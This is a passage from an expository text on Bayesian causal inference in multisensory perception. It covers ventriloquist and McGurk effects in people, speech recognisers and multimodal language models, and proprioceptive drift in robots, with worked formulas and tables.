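The standard remedy is to treat the number of sources as another unknown. In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) built an ideal observer that assumes either one source produces both readings or two independent sources produce one each. The observer starts with a prior probability that there is one source and a Gaussian prior over positions, here with mean 0 and SD τ.

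It then calculates how probable the two readings are in each case, adding up over all the positions the sources might have:

p(v, a | one source) = ∫ p(v | s) p(a | s) p(s) ds

p(v, a | two sources) = ∫ p(v | s) p(s) ds × ∫ p(a | s) p(s) ds

With a single source, one position s has to explain both readings. With two, each reading gets its own. All the terms are Gaussian, so the integrals have exact solutions:

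p(v, a | one source) = exp(−[(v − a)²τ² + v²σa² + a²σv²] / 2D) / (2π√D), where D = σv²σa² + σv²τ² + σa²τ²

p(v, a | two sources) = exp(−v² / 2(σv² + τ²) − a² / 2(σa² + τ²)) / (2π√((σv² + τ²)(σa² + τ²)))

The term (v − a)² makes a single source less probable as the readings move apart. Bayes' rule turns the two likelihoods into a posterior probability of one source:

P(one source | v, a) = p(v, a | one source) × P(one source) / [p(v, a | one source) × P(one source) + p(v, a | two sources) × P(two sources)]

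The observer also makes two estimates of where the sound is. If there is one source, it fuses both cues with the position prior. If there are two, it ignores the light and combines the sound with the prior alone:

sound estimate for one source = (v/σv² + a/σa²) / (1/σv² + 1/σa² + 1/τ²)

sound estimate for two sources = (a/σa²) / (1/σa² + 1/τ²)

A perceptual system can derive its answer from these two estimates in several ways. Model averaging weights each estimate by the posterior probability of its case. Model selection uses only the estimate for the more probable case.

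In the light-and-sound example, let τ be 15 degrees and let the prior probability of one source be 0.5. With the sound at 10 degrees, the likelihoods are 0.00030 for one source and 0.00055 for two, so the probability of one source is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.55), or about 0.36. The table gives the results for three positions of the sound, with the light fixed at 0 degrees and the readings equal to the true positions.

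| Sound at | Probability of one source | Estimate if one source | Estimate if two sources | Model selection | Model averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.67 | 0.2° | 4.5° | 0.2° | 1.6° |
| 10° | 0.36 | 0.4° | 9.0° | 9.0° | 5.9° |
| 20° | 0.003 | 0.8° | 18.0° | 18.0° | 17.9° |

At 20 degrees the observer separates the cues almost completely. Its estimate is still 2 degrees too close to the middle, almost entirely because of ordinary shrinkage towards the position prior. At 10 degrees the averaged estimate is off by 4.1 degrees, 1 degree from the prior and 3.1 from the light. The light shifts the estimate most, by about 3.5 degrees, when the sound is about 8 degrees away. The shift is smaller for nearer sounds because they are already close to the light, and for more distant ones because the observer increasingly treats the cues as having separate sources.

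These figures are for readings without noise. If the same scene repeats many times with microphone noise, the averaged estimates for a sound at 10 degrees have a mean of about 7 degrees, so the conditional bias is still about 3 degrees.

Model selection behaves differently in the middle range, where a small change in the microphone reading can move the reported location of the sound by 7 degrees. The two cases are equally probable when the sound is 8.1 degrees from the light. A sound just inside that distance is reported at 0.3 degrees, and one just outside it at 7.3 degrees.

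### Why an ideal observer still makes the error

The observer in the example has the right priors and noise figures, but it still errs because one source and two sources can produce the same readings. When the camera reads 0 degrees and the microphones read 10, the light and sound share a source 36% of the time, and the microphones are off by about 10 degrees. The other 64% of the time, there are two sources. The observer must give the same answer whenever it gets these readings, so any answer that suits one case will be wrong for the other.

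*Setting up for failure* (2025) trained neural networks on this task and notes that the posterior for the sound typically has two peaks when the cues are separated. In the example, a tall, narrow peak lies near the light and a low, broad one lies near 9 degrees. The best answer then depends heavily on the loss function. The table compares four rules for these readings, including probability matching, which picks one of the two cases at random in proportion to its probability.

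| Rule | Sound placed at | Mean squared error (square degrees) | Chance of being within 2° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced fusion | 0.4° | 63 | 39% |
| Model selection | 9.0° | 41 | 21% |
| Probability matching | 0.4° or 9.0° | 49 | 27% |
| Model averaging | 5.9° | 32 | 17% |

Model averaging has the smallest squared error, although it places the sound where neither the one-source nor the two-source case would put it. If only answers within 2 degrees count as successes, averaging is the worst of the four strategies and placing the sound at the light is the best. The observer then shows the full ventriloquist effect even though it has calculated that two sources are more probable. This happens because a single source would confine the sound to a narrow range, whereas with two sources the sound could be almost anywhere within a wide one.

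The causal inference model does improve the system's confidence estimate. For these readings the posterior SD is 5.6 degrees, compared with 0.98 under forced fusion and 4.7 from the sound and prior alone. The conflict therefore makes the observer less certain about the sound's location than it would be without a camera.

No rule for processing the original two readings can remove the error, but better sensors would narrow the range of conflicts that cause it. With a microphone SD of 2 degrees instead of 5, the greatest shift in the sound's estimated position toward the light drops from about 3.5 to 1.9 degrees, and occurs when the sound is about 4 degrees from the light. A further cue to whether the light and sound share a source, such as their relative timing, would also help.

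### How well the model describes people

Körding and colleagues tested the model on 19 people. A brief flash and noise each came from one of five positions between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right, and participants pressed keys to report both positions. With four adjustable parameters, the model accounted for 97% of the variance in the pooled responses. The flash affected where people heard the noise, but less so when the two were farther apart. The forced-fusion model predicted far too much influence, and a model that never combined the cues predicted too little.

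The fitted noise was 2.1 degrees for vision and 9.2 degrees for hearing, and the fitted prior probability of a common source was only 0.28. With these values, the formulas give only about a 39% chance that a light and a sound share a source when both seem to come from straight ahead. Participants were therefore reluctant to combine the cues, which Körding and colleagues used to explain why the biases were smaller than they would be if participants were certain of a common source.

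They also applied the model to an earlier experiment in which people said whether a flash and a sound had one cause. When people reported one cause, they pointed close to the light, but when they reported two, they pointed slightly to the far side of the sound. Earlier models of cue combination had predicted only attraction to the light, but the causal inference model reproduces this repulsion from the light as a selection effect. People report two causes mainly on trials where sensory noise has made the sound seem further from the light, so the average over those trials is biased outward. An engineer who examined only the events that a machine had classified as having separate sources would find the same bias.

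A review, *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, reports that across many such experiments people gradually shift from combining cues to separating them as the distance between the cues grows, with partial combination at intermediate distances. It is less clear which rule people use. Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010), in *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, fitted all three rules to each of 146 people who located lights and sounds. Among the 110 whose results clearly favoured one rule, probability matching was the best fit for 75%, model averaging for 16% and model selection for 9%. But when participants in *Did you see the sound?* judged the number of flashes, model averaging was the most common best fit, at 59%, and probability matching the least common, at 18%.

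Probability matching neither minimizes squared error nor picks the right case most often. If most people use it when locating sounds, they may infer the sources by Bayes' rule but still give answers that aren't optimal.

### The same errors with a camera and microphones

In *Perception-Inspired Bayesian Causal Fusion for Audiovisual Source Localization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the model to an artificial system. An existing audio network estimates the type and direction of each sound ten times a second. An existing object detector finds things in the video that could make that type of sound, such as a person for speech. The causal inference layer then calculates the probability that the sound came from each visible candidate, or from none of them, and averages the resulting directions. Lee and colleagues compared this method with forced fusion, which always combined the sound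 with the nearest suitable object, and with a simple rule that fused the sound and object only if they were less than 20 degrees apart.

| Method | Average direction error, all sounds | Source on screen | Source off screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 30.4° | 28.2° | 31.0° |
| Forced fusion | 61.5° | 12.7° | 89.2° |
| Fuse if within 20° | 29.6° | 26.2° | 31.0° |
| Causal inference | 29.5° | 25.4° | 31.2° |

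The test covered sounds for which the detector had found at least one suitable object. About two thirds of these sounds came from outside the camera's view. Lee and colleagues estimated standard deviations of 14.7 degrees for the audio and 5.5 degrees for the video, which give the video about 88% of the weight under the fusion formula. So when someone spoke behind the camera while another person stood silently in front of it, forced fusion moved the voice most of the way to the silent person. This is the ventriloquist effect in an engineered system, with a measured loss of accuracy. But Lee and colleagues included forced fusion to show what goes wrong without causal inference, so their result doesn't show that engineers deploy systems with this fault.

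The remedy is also hard to get right. Causal inference avoided nearly all the harm for off-screen sounds, but it kept less than 3 of the 15 degrees of improvement that forced fusion gave for on-screen sounds. Overall, it beat the 20-degree rule by about a tenth of a degree.

A system can also learn the ventriloquist effect without anyone programming the fusion formula. In *Explaining the Effect of Likelihood Manipulation and Prior through a Neural Network*, Ursino, Cuppini and colleagues simulated two rows of 180 neurons, one for sight and one for hearing, with no connections between the rows at the start. Over 90,000 training inputs, connections grew between neurons that were often active together. The trained network showed a ventriloquist effect that agreed with human data. Ursino and colleagues built the network to study the brain, but the result suggests that exposure to matching sights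 and sounds may be enough to produce the effect in other trained networks.

### The sound-induced flash illusion

The same reasoning applies to judging how many events occurred. In the sound-induced flash illusion, extra beeps make one flash look like several because hearing is usually more reliable than vision for timing. Shams and colleagues modelled the illusion in 2005 with a prior over combinations of flashes and beeps. According to Körding and colleagues, that prior had 25 parameters, far more than the causal inference model needs.

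Suppose the visual system registers one flash with an SD of 0.6 and the auditory system registers two beeps with an SD of 0.25. Ignoring any prior over numbers, fusing the two cues gives (1/0.36 + 2/0.0625) / (1/0.36 + 1/0.0625), or about 1.85 events. Treating the sources as separate gives one flash. Under model averaging, the estimated number of flashes is 1 + 0.85 times the probability of a common source, which rounds to two once that probability exceeds about 0.59. A modest change in the evidence about the source can therefore change the rounded estimate by a whole flash.

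Delaying one set of signals should weaken the illusion, because it makes a common source less probable. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 people in *Crossmodal interaction of flashes and beeps across time and number*. When shown one flash with two beeps, people reported the number of flashes correctly 43% of the time if the two streams began together and 78% of the time if they began half a second apart. The delay also weakened the opposite illusion, in which two flashes with one beep look like a single flash, and accuracy rose from 71% to 89%. Zhu and colleagues extended the model by multiplying the likelihood of the counts by the likelihood of the timings, so that agreement in one can partly make up for disagreement in the other.

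When the numbers matched, separating the streams in time slightly reduced people's fitted accuracy at counting flashes, from about 91% to 83%. The tendency to combine the senses therefore helps on these trials, even though it causes the illusion when the numbers differ.

### When the stated reliabilities are wrong

So far the system has had the correct noise level for each sensor. Suppose instead that fog raises the camera's SD from 1 to 10 degrees, but the system still uses 1. Even if the light and sound share a source, forced fusion still gives the camera 96% of the weight. The fused estimate then has an actual SD of 9.6 degrees, while the system reports 0.98. Fusion with the correct weights would have an SD of 4.5 degrees. The microphones alone would have an SD of 5, so adding the camera makes the estimate worse, and the reported SD doesn't show this.

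In the causal inference model, a wrong noise figure also changes how surprising a conflict seems. In the earlier example, with the light at 0 degrees and the sound at 10, a system that believes the microphones have an SD of 10 degrees instead of 5 attributes more of the conflict to noise. The probability of one source rises from 0.36 to 0.56, and the averaged estimate moves from 5.9 to 3.1 degrees, so the error grows from 4.1 to 6.9 degrees.

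Underestimating the noise causes the opposite problem. If the system uses an SD of 2.5 degrees, it calculates a probability of less than 1% that there is one source and places the sound at 9.7 degrees, which is nearly right if there are two. But it will also treat many single events as two. When a light and sound both come from 0 degrees, the microphones will be off by at least 7.5 degrees in about one event in eight. At 7.5 degrees, the system calculates a 12% probability of a single source, when the correct figure is 54%.

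People may make this second mistake. Zhu and colleagues cite a model-fitting study by Hong and colleagues, which found that observers systematically underestimate their uncertainty about where and when sounds occur. People seem to adjust well in other respects. In *Bayesian Causal Inference Accounts for Multisensory Filling-In at the Blind Spot*, Chan, Stiles and colleagues (2025) had 20 people judge flashes and beeps, with some flashes falling on the blind spot, where the retina has no light receptors. The fitted visual noise was higher there than at a matched visible location, while the prior for a common source stayed the same. A machine that stores one fixed noise value for its camera cannot adjust this way.

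Calibrating each sensor well on its own may not be enough either. Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, tested 15 people with lights and sounds, separately and together. Sensory noise was lowest straight ahead and higher towards the sides, and it increased when both senses were in use. If a machine's sensors behaved similarly, measuring noise one sensor at a time and near the centre would underestimate the noise when the sensors are used together or towards the sides.

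Underestimating the audio noise may have made the system that Lee and colleagues tested less accurate. They estimated the audio SD of 14.7 degrees from training data, but audio errors in the test averaged about 30 degrees. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the test average gives every type of sound equal weight. But if the audio was noisier in the test than the system assumed, the system would have treated many sounds from visible sources as too far from those sources to belong to them. It would then have kept its audio estimate in cases where the camera could have corrected it.

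## The McGurk effect in audio-visual speech recognisers

In the standard demonstration of the McGurk effect, the sound "ba" plays over a video of someone saying "ga", and many people hear "da". Listeners have to name a syllable or a word, so a compromise between two syllables can be a third syllable that nobody said, whereas a compromise between the positions of a light and a sound is just another position.

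### Why "ba" and "ga" can give "da"

Talkers close their lips to say "ba" but keep them open for "da" and "ga". Open lips are therefore strong evidence against "ba" but do little to distinguish "da" from "ga". "Da" also sounds fairly similar to "ba". Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A deep neural network model of audiovisual speech recognition*, trace this explanation to McGurk and MacDonald, who first described the effect in 1976.

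Bayes' rule shows how the compromise syllable can be the most probable. The likelihoods in this table are invented, and the calculation assumes that the three syllables are equally common and that one talker produced both cues.

| Syllable | Likelihood from the sound | Likelihood from the lips | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ba" | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| "da" | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.108 | 0.72 |
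| "ga" | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.028 | 0.18 |

The sound alone favours "ba" and the lips alone favour "ga", but "da" has the highest posterior because neither cue is strong evidence against it. A clearer sound, with likelihoods of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, would give "ba" the highest posterior, at 0.68. So if a system combines the cues in this way, noise in the audio should produce more "da" responses.

*A Causal Inference Model Explains Perception of the McGurk Effect* (Magnotti and Beauchamp, 2017) tries to explain why people fuse the two cues in some cases and not in others. Its model places syllables on a plane with one axis for auditory features and one for visual features, and puts "da" between "ba" and "ga" on both. Each cue carries some information about both axes, since hearing "ba" implies that the lips were closed, but it is 1.5 times as noisy on the other sense's axis. The fusion formula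 therefore gives the sound about 69% of the weight on the auditory axis and 31% on the visual one. If "ba" is at 0 and "ga" at 1 on both axes, hearing "ba" while seeing "ga" gives a fused point at 0.31 on the auditory axis and 0.69 on the visual axis, which is close to "da".

With forced fusion, the model predicts "da" more than 99% of the time for the McGurk pairing, a "ba" sound with "ga" lips. The 60 people Magnotti and Beauchamp tested chose "da" on only 40% of trials and "ba" on 57%. Forced fusion did worse on the reverse pairing, a "ga" sound with "ba" lips. The model again predicted "da" almost every time, while people chose "ga" on 96% of trials. With causal inference added, the model predicted 49% "da" for the McGurk pairing and 97% "ga" for the reverse. The reversed cues combine to a point further from any real syllable, which makes a single talker less plausible. Magnotti and Beauchamp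 chose the model's settings by hand instead of fitting them to these responses, so the close match is fairly good evidence for the explanation.

### How AV-HuBERT combines voice and lips

Most recent tests of the effect in machines use AV-HuBERT, a neural network that transcribes speech from sound and lip movements. *Robust Self-Supervised Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Shi, Hsu and Mohamed, 2022) describes the version used as a speech recogniser. One part of the network extracts features from video of the mouth at 25 frames per second, and another extracts features from the sound at 100 frames per second. The network stacks each group of four audio frames and joins it to one video frame (Wang, Liu and Bell, 2025, *The role of audio-visual integration in the time course of phonetic encoding*). A series of transformer layers, 24 in the large version, then processes the joined sequence,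 and a decoder turns the result into text.

The network first learns from recordings without transcripts. A separate algorithm sorts short stretches of speech into clusters, at first using only the sound, and the network has to predict the clusters for stretches hidden from it. According to *Is Lip Region-of-Interest Sufficient for Lipreading?* (2022), the training procedure also sometimes removes a whole stream, so the network must sometimes work out the sound from the lips alone. It then learns to transcribe from recordings with transcripts.

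No component of AV-HuBERT is designed to compute a noise variance or the probability that a voice and a face belong together. If the network weights cues by reliability, that weighting is learned and encoded somewhere in its 325 million parameters.

Lip movements are very useful for recognising speech in noise. Shi and colleagues tested the large model on recorded talks and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken.

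| Condition | Sound only | Sound and lips |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Babble as loud as the speech (0 dB) | 15.7% | 5.8% |
| Babble with ten times the power (−10 dB) | 97.5% | 34.9% |
| One other talker with ten times the power (−10 dB) | 81.7% | 11.4% |

The figures in decibels are signal-to-noise ratios, so lower values mean more noise.

### Training in noise strengthens the effect

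A recogniser trained only on clean speech can predict nearly everything from the sound, so it may learn to neglect the lips. Shi and colleagues therefore mixed noise into a quarter of the training examples. In a smaller version of AV-HuBERT, adding noise at both stages of training cut the error rate on noisy speech from 28.2% to 10.3% and hardly changed the error rate on clean speech. Learning to rely on the lips therefore did not make the recogniser worse by the usual measure, its error rate.

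Combining lip movements with sound has a drawback when the two disagree. Grasse and Tata (2024), in *Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect*, tested this with nine sets of three words. In one set, the sound "mail" and lips saying "deal" can combine into "nail". A man and a woman each recorded every word five times. The networks were two sizes of AV-HuBERT, an older recogniser called Deep AVSR, and a small network of Grasse and Tata's own. They compared each network's internal representation of a mismatched clip with its representations of matched clips of the three words, and took the nearest word as the network's answer.

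Every network gave more McGurk answers and more lip answers when trained on noisy speech than on clean speech. AV-HuBERT relied more on lips without a general loss of accuracy, since both base models identified over 90% of ordinary words. The comparison is weaker for Deep AVSR, because the clean-trained version identified only 69% of ordinary words and the noise-trained version 83%.

Grasse and Tata then trained their own network at six signal-to-noise ratios, from 10 dB down to −15 dB. McGurk answers and answers matching the lips became more common as noise increased, up to −5 dB, where the noise has about three times the power of the speech. At −10 and −15 dB the network always gave the word in the sound, although it still identified at least 95% of ordinary words. Grasse and Tata could not explain why the other answers disappeared. This happened in one small network that fused words less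 often than the larger ones, so it may not apply to full recognisers.

In the control condition, 14 people heard the sounds with a blank screen and chose the McGurk word on 74.4% of trials and the spoken word on 25.1%. Their McGurk answers with video are therefore poor evidence that the lips changed what they heard. The networks mostly chose the spoken word when the video was blank, so this problem weakens the comparison with people far more than the finding about training noise.

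Researchers had found McGurk effects in networks before 2024. Grasse and Tata credit Ngiam and colleagues with finding one in 2011, in a network trained on recordings of spoken letters and digits. Ngiam and colleagues added noise in training because it improved recognition, but they did not test whether it affected the illusion. Their result counts against Boyce and colleagues' 2020 claim that nobody had reported illusions in purpose-built systems, unless that claim covers only finished products.

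### Two tests of AV-HuBERT as a recogniser

Ma and colleagues examined the text that AV-HuBERT produces. They dubbed the sound "ba" onto videos of eight talkers saying "ga". They also made 100 variants of the network by adding small random changes to connections in its first six transformer layers, as a rough stand-in for differences between people. They compared the results with responses from 100 people who had watched the same clips in an earlier experiment and could answer freely. For the network, they scored each of the five most likely transcriptions by its first sound and weighted each score by the transcription's probability.

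| Response | AV-HuBERT, sound "ba" alone | AV-HuBERT, sound "ba" with "ga" lips | People, sound "ba" with "ga" lips |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ba" | 85% | 41% | 44% |
| Fusion, such as "da" or "tha" | 0% | 21% | 41% |
| No first consonant, such as "ah" | 9% | 30% | 3% |
| "fa" | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| "ga" | 0% | 0.3% | 6% |

Showing "ga" lips cut the network's correct answers by about half. This is a systematic error from combining cues, so it meets the definition of an illusion in a machine. On matched syllables, the network was correct 94% of the time, compared with 97% for people.

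The network and people gave answers other than "ba" at nearly the same rate, 59% and 56%, but they made different mistakes. Half of the network's errors had no first consonant. It gave the same kind of answer 58% of the time when it saw "ga" lips without any sound, so Ma and colleagues suggest that it may have been following the lips. Fusion responses are better evidence of a compromise between lips and sound, because they made up only 6% of answers to the lips alone and almost none of the answers to the sound alone. Judged by fusion responses, the network showed the illusion about half as often as people did. People also varied more, from 0% to 100% non-"ba" answers, while the network's variants ranged from 38% to 85%.

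*Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise* (Portillo López, 2026) found a much higher fusion rate with the same large AV-HuBERT model. For 25 mismatched clips made from recordings of Spanish speakers, the model output "da" 17 times and "ba" 8 times. With matching "ba" lips, it output "ba" for 24 of 25 clips. Of 44 people who each saw one mismatched clip, 21 reported "da".

The network was also confident in its fused answers. The average probability of "da" was 82%, which Portillo López found comparable to the network's confidence in correct answers on matched clips. This average presumably covers only the clips where the network answered "da". It could hardly be that high over all 25, because "da" must have had less than half the probability on the 8 clips where the network answered "ba". These probabilities are the network's normalised outputs, and Portillo López did not test whether they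 match how often the network is right. Still, someone who checked only the transcripts with low probabilities would miss most of these errors.

### Why the fusion rates differ

Differences in scoring probably explain part of the gap between 21% and 68%. Ma and colleagues accepted any first sound and found 18 different ones, while Portillo López tracked only "ba", "da" and "ga", which leaves no category for answers such as "ah". Counting only those three categories in Ma and colleagues' results raises the fusion rate from 21% to about 34%. In an earlier experiment, the same group (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *How do artificial neural networks (ANNs) respond to audiovisual illusions*) sorted answers into three categories and also found a fusion rate of 34%, compared with 46% for 128 people. That experiment used different clips (20 recordings of "ba" dubbed onto one video of "ga"), so the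 exact agreement is partly luck.

The scoring also undermines Portillo López's contrast between people, whose answers vary, and a "deterministic" network that never answers outside the expected syllables. With open scoring, AV-HuBERT's answers were about as varied as those of people, who produced 17 different first sounds.

Scoring doesn't explain the remaining gap between 34% and 68%. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it either, since the 95% interval for the fusion rate, based on 25 clips, runs from about 48% to 83%. The clips may have contributed, because the speakers were Spanish while the network was trained to transcribe English, and because Portillo López lined up the burst of the "ba" with the widest opening of the lips. He also had no audio-only condition. Matching lips may have helped the network recognise some unclear sounds in the control clips, so the study can't show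 how many of the 17 errors the "ga" lips caused.

Small samples also limit his comparison with people. He treats the nearly equal rates of "ba" answers, 32.0% for the network and 31.8% for people, as a sign that the network has captured how strongly people resist misleading lip movements. But the network's rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 52%. It is also unclear whether the network fuses more often than people, because a standard test comparing its 17 fusions out of 25 with their 21 out of 44 gives a p-value of about 0.10.

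Grasse and Tata measured how the sound and lip movements affect the network's internal representation. Their nearest-neighbour method always returns one of three words, even if the representation is far from all of them. It also bypasses the decoder, whereas transcripts partly reflect what the decoder has learned about likely text. Their rates therefore can't be compared directly with those from either study of transcripts.

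### Whether this is optimal inference

Some evidence suggests reliability weighting. In *Bayesian integration of audiovisual speech by DNN models*, Ma (2025) reports that AV-HuBERT answered "da" for a "ba" sound paired with lips saying "ga", and "fa" for the same sound paired with lips saying "fa", as people usually do. The lip movements for "fa" are very distinctive, so a reliability rule should weight them heavily. Adding noise to the sound produced more "da" answers, as the worked example predicts.

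But this conference abstract gives no figures, and many rules besides the optimal one would rely less on a noisier sound. A stronger test, which none of these studies runs, would compare the weight the network gives each sense with the optimal weight, as Ernst and Banks did for people judging the height of a bar. This would be harder for speech. Ma and colleagues note that words in noise may need 50 or more dimensions to describe, and nobody has built a Bayesian model that covers arbitrary speech.

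The effect of training noise is ambiguous. Training with noise is useful for a recogniser that must work in noise, because it teaches the network to use the lips. But Grasse and Tata tested their network with clean sound. An ideal observer that could judge the noise in the current clip would rely on clean sound regardless of its training. The network seems instead to have kept some of the weight on lips that suited its training, which would be model mismatch, as with the camera whose stored noise figure is wrong in fog. The collapse at −10 dB is even harder to reconcile with reliability weighting, which would favour the lips more as training sound gets worse.

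The reverse pairing gives some support to the idea that AV-HuBERT has learned something like causal inference. When Ma and colleagues played "ga" with "ba" lips, the network identified the syllable as "ga" 91% of the time, close to the 96% for people. Under forced fusion, Magnotti and Beauchamp's model predicts "da" here, so AV-HuBERT does not behave like that version of the model. Part of its training could encourage causal inference. Grasse and Tata point out that the procedure replaces masked stretches of video with lips from other recordings, which forces the network to detect mismatches. It is also possible that the "ga" sound was simply clear enough to outweigh the lips.

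Other tests suggest that AV-HuBERT does not use lip movements especially well. In preliminary results reported in *Multimodal Integration in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Schweitzer, Montagnini and colleagues found its integration of sight and sound mediocre compared with that of humans. Wang and colleagues found that information about speech sounds became available in AV-HuBERT only about 20 milliseconds earlier than in its audio-only counterpart, although lip movements can precede the voice by 100 to 300 milliseconds. They attribute even that small lead to the stacking of audio frames, and they suspect that the initial training on clusters of sounds ties the visual features to the timing of the audio.

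Some of the "ah" answers in the McGurk tests may reflect the kind of text AV-HuBERT was trained on rather than how it combines audio and visual cues. *The Lipreading Gap* (Jain and Harte, 2026) tested three kinds of lip-reading system, including AV-HuBERT, on 2,189 silent clips of single words. The systems' errors depended more on how often a word appeared in the training transcripts than on how easy people found it to lip-read, with average correlations of 0.35 and 0.22 respectively. AV-HuBERT matched more of the visible mouth shapes than human lip-readers did, yet it made more word errors. Its training transcripts came from TED talks, where an isolated "ba" must be rare.

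Lip movements can systematically mislead a recogniser, and training that improves recognition in noise can make this worse. The evidence does not show that AV-HuBERT is Bayes-optimal, or that its errors have the same cause as people's.

### Mismatched sound and video in multimodal language models

Multimodal language models answer questions about video in ordinary text, and researchers have tested several of them on clips with the wrong soundtrack. These tests mostly use everyday sounds, so the typical error is to report hearing something that only the images suggest, or seeing something that only the audio suggests. *MAD* (2026) gives an example of each from the model VideoLLaMA2. In one clip, metal duck-shaped targets appear while shots ring out, and the model reports loud quacking. In another, a dog runs while sheep bleat nearby, and the model reports seeing sheep.

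Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, measured such errors with 658 short clips in which a visible object makes the sound. They made a mismatched copy of each clip by swapping in another soundtrack, such as barking over a church bell, and then asked models separately what the video showed and what the sound was. Accuracy fell by roughly 20–25% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 15–20% for VideoLLaMA2 on both kinds of question. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite and PandaGPT kept nearly all their accuracy on the pictures but fell to between 1% and 4% on the sounds, because they were in effect answering questions about sound from the picture.

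When Chen and colleagues removed the sound, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite still gave the original sound as its answer 59.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni 46.6%. The questions asked for a category of sound, so guessing from the picture was reasonable. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports errors that are harder to excuse. When the researchers muted an object and asked directly whether its sound was present, Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 2.5 struggled to recognise that it was absent.

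Most videos have matching sound, so a picture of a dog is good evidence of barking, and an ideal observer with a poor microphone would rely on it. But the models often have better evidence. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) examined the internal layers of one model and found detailed information about the sound in the middle layers. When sound and picture conflicted, later layers favoured the picture, and the sound information mostly did not reach the answer. The model also responded to sounds much as the vision-language model it was built from did, which suggests that it had too little training on audio. This looks more like poor use of the cues than an optimal compromise between them.

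*When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) compares the problem to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading unintended cues from people. Ordinary videos don't reveal this kind of shortcut, because a model that ignores the soundtrack can still describe the sound correctly.

Stronger models do better. In *TraceAV-Bench* (2026), which uses long videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.6 on questions where the picture could mislead a model about the sound, and 79.9 where the sound could mislead it about the picture. Qwen3-Omni scored 65.7 and 69.9, and Video-SALMONN 2 scored 45.7 and 39.3. The direction of the error also depends on the test. *C³PO* (2026) found that models often relied too much on text or sound and overlooked the video. Gemini 3.1 Pro still did much worse than people on this test, even though a Gemini model had generated the test material, which may have given Gemini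 an advantage.

To handle conflicts by causal inference, a model must at least be able to tell whether sound and picture belong together. Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) tested VideoLLaMA 2 on this in *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, and its yes-or-no answers were close to chance in all three configurations they tried. Aligning the two streams more closely in time changed how often the model said yes, but did not make it better at recognising a mismatch.

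## Robots that misjudge the position of an arm or a sound

To reach for something, a robot needs to estimate where its arm is, often using both joint-angle sensors and a camera. People likewise combine sight with proprioception, the sense of where their body parts are. In the rubber-hand illusion, combining these senses leads people to misjudge where their hand is, and several research groups have reproduced this error in robots.

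### The illusion in people

Botvinick and Cohen first reported the rubber hand illusion in 1998. When someone strokes a rubber hand in time with a participant's hidden hand, many participants feel that the rubber hand is theirs and judge their hidden hand to be closer to it than it is. Researchers call this shift in judged position proprioceptive drift, and measure it by asking participants to locate the hidden hand before and after the stroking.

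The error in where people feel their hand to be can extend to the elbow. In *Rubber Hand Illusion Affects Joint Angle Perception*, Butz, Kutter and Lorenz (2014) had people adjust an angle on a screen to match the felt angle of their elbow. The illusion shifted their settings towards an angle consistent with the rubber hand's position.

Drift and the feeling of ownership can change independently. Frisco, Bruno and Romano (2026), in *Trust me, you are there*, found that misleading verbal information shifted where people felt their hand was, but the feeling of ownership grew only after the illusion. *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator* (2026) cites an experiment in which ownership ratings changed but measures of felt position hardly did. Robot studies use drift, which is a position error and requires no assumption about what a machine experiences.

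In *Drifting perceptual patterns suggest prediction errors fusion rather than hypothesis selection*, Hinz, Lanillos and colleagues (2018) tested 20 people and a robot. The participants' real hands stayed in one place while the experimenters put a rubber hand at six different distances.

| Distance between hands | Average human drift | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 14.9 mm | 0.024 |
| 20 cm | 12.8 mm | 0.011 |
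| 25 cm | 13.2 mm | 0.034 |
| 30 cm | 4.4 mm | 0.260 |
| 35 cm | 7.8 mm | 0.074 |
| 40 cm | 5.5 mm | 0.471 |

Drift was significant at the three shorter distances and not at the three longer ones. After correction for six tests, drift was not significant at any single distance, although the average over the three shorter distances was. The data are also too noisy to show that drift disappears beyond 25 cm. At 35 cm, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 17 mm, which includes the average drift at 15 cm.

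### Estimating position by minimising prediction error

The robot in this experiment estimated its arm's position by repeatedly correcting a guess. It used the current guess to predict each sensor's reading. The difference between the actual and predicted readings is the prediction error, also called the innovation. The robot then adjusted the guess to reduce these errors, giving more weight to the more reliable sensors.

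If we describe everything as a position along a line, the update is

change in x = (p − x)/σp² + (v − x)/σv² − (x − μ)/σx²

Here x is the current estimate, p is the hand position implied by the joint sensors, v is the position of the touched arm in the camera image, and μ is the position expected beforehand. Each σ² is the variance of the corresponding source. The real robot estimated three joint angles, so it also needed a function that predicts where the hand appears in the image for any set of angles. It learned this function from examples of its own movements. The function's slope converts an error in the image into a correction to the angles.

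The estimate stops changing when the terms add up to zero. In the simplified equation, this happens when x is the average of p, v and μ, each weighted by its reliability. The procedure therefore reaches the same answer as the fusion formula with a prior added, but in small steps.

Suppose the joint sensors correctly put the hand at 0 cm with a variance of 1, and the camera shows a fake arm at 15 cm with a variance of 9. This example leaves out the prior because the robot also adjusts μ as it goes. The robot's estimate starts at 0, and the first calculated change is 15/9, or 1.67. If the robot moves its estimate by half of each calculated change, the estimate goes to 0.83, 1.20 and 1.37 cm, and eventually settles at 1.5 cm, so the robot misjudges its hand's position even though its joint sensors are correct.

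### A robot arm that drifts towards a fake

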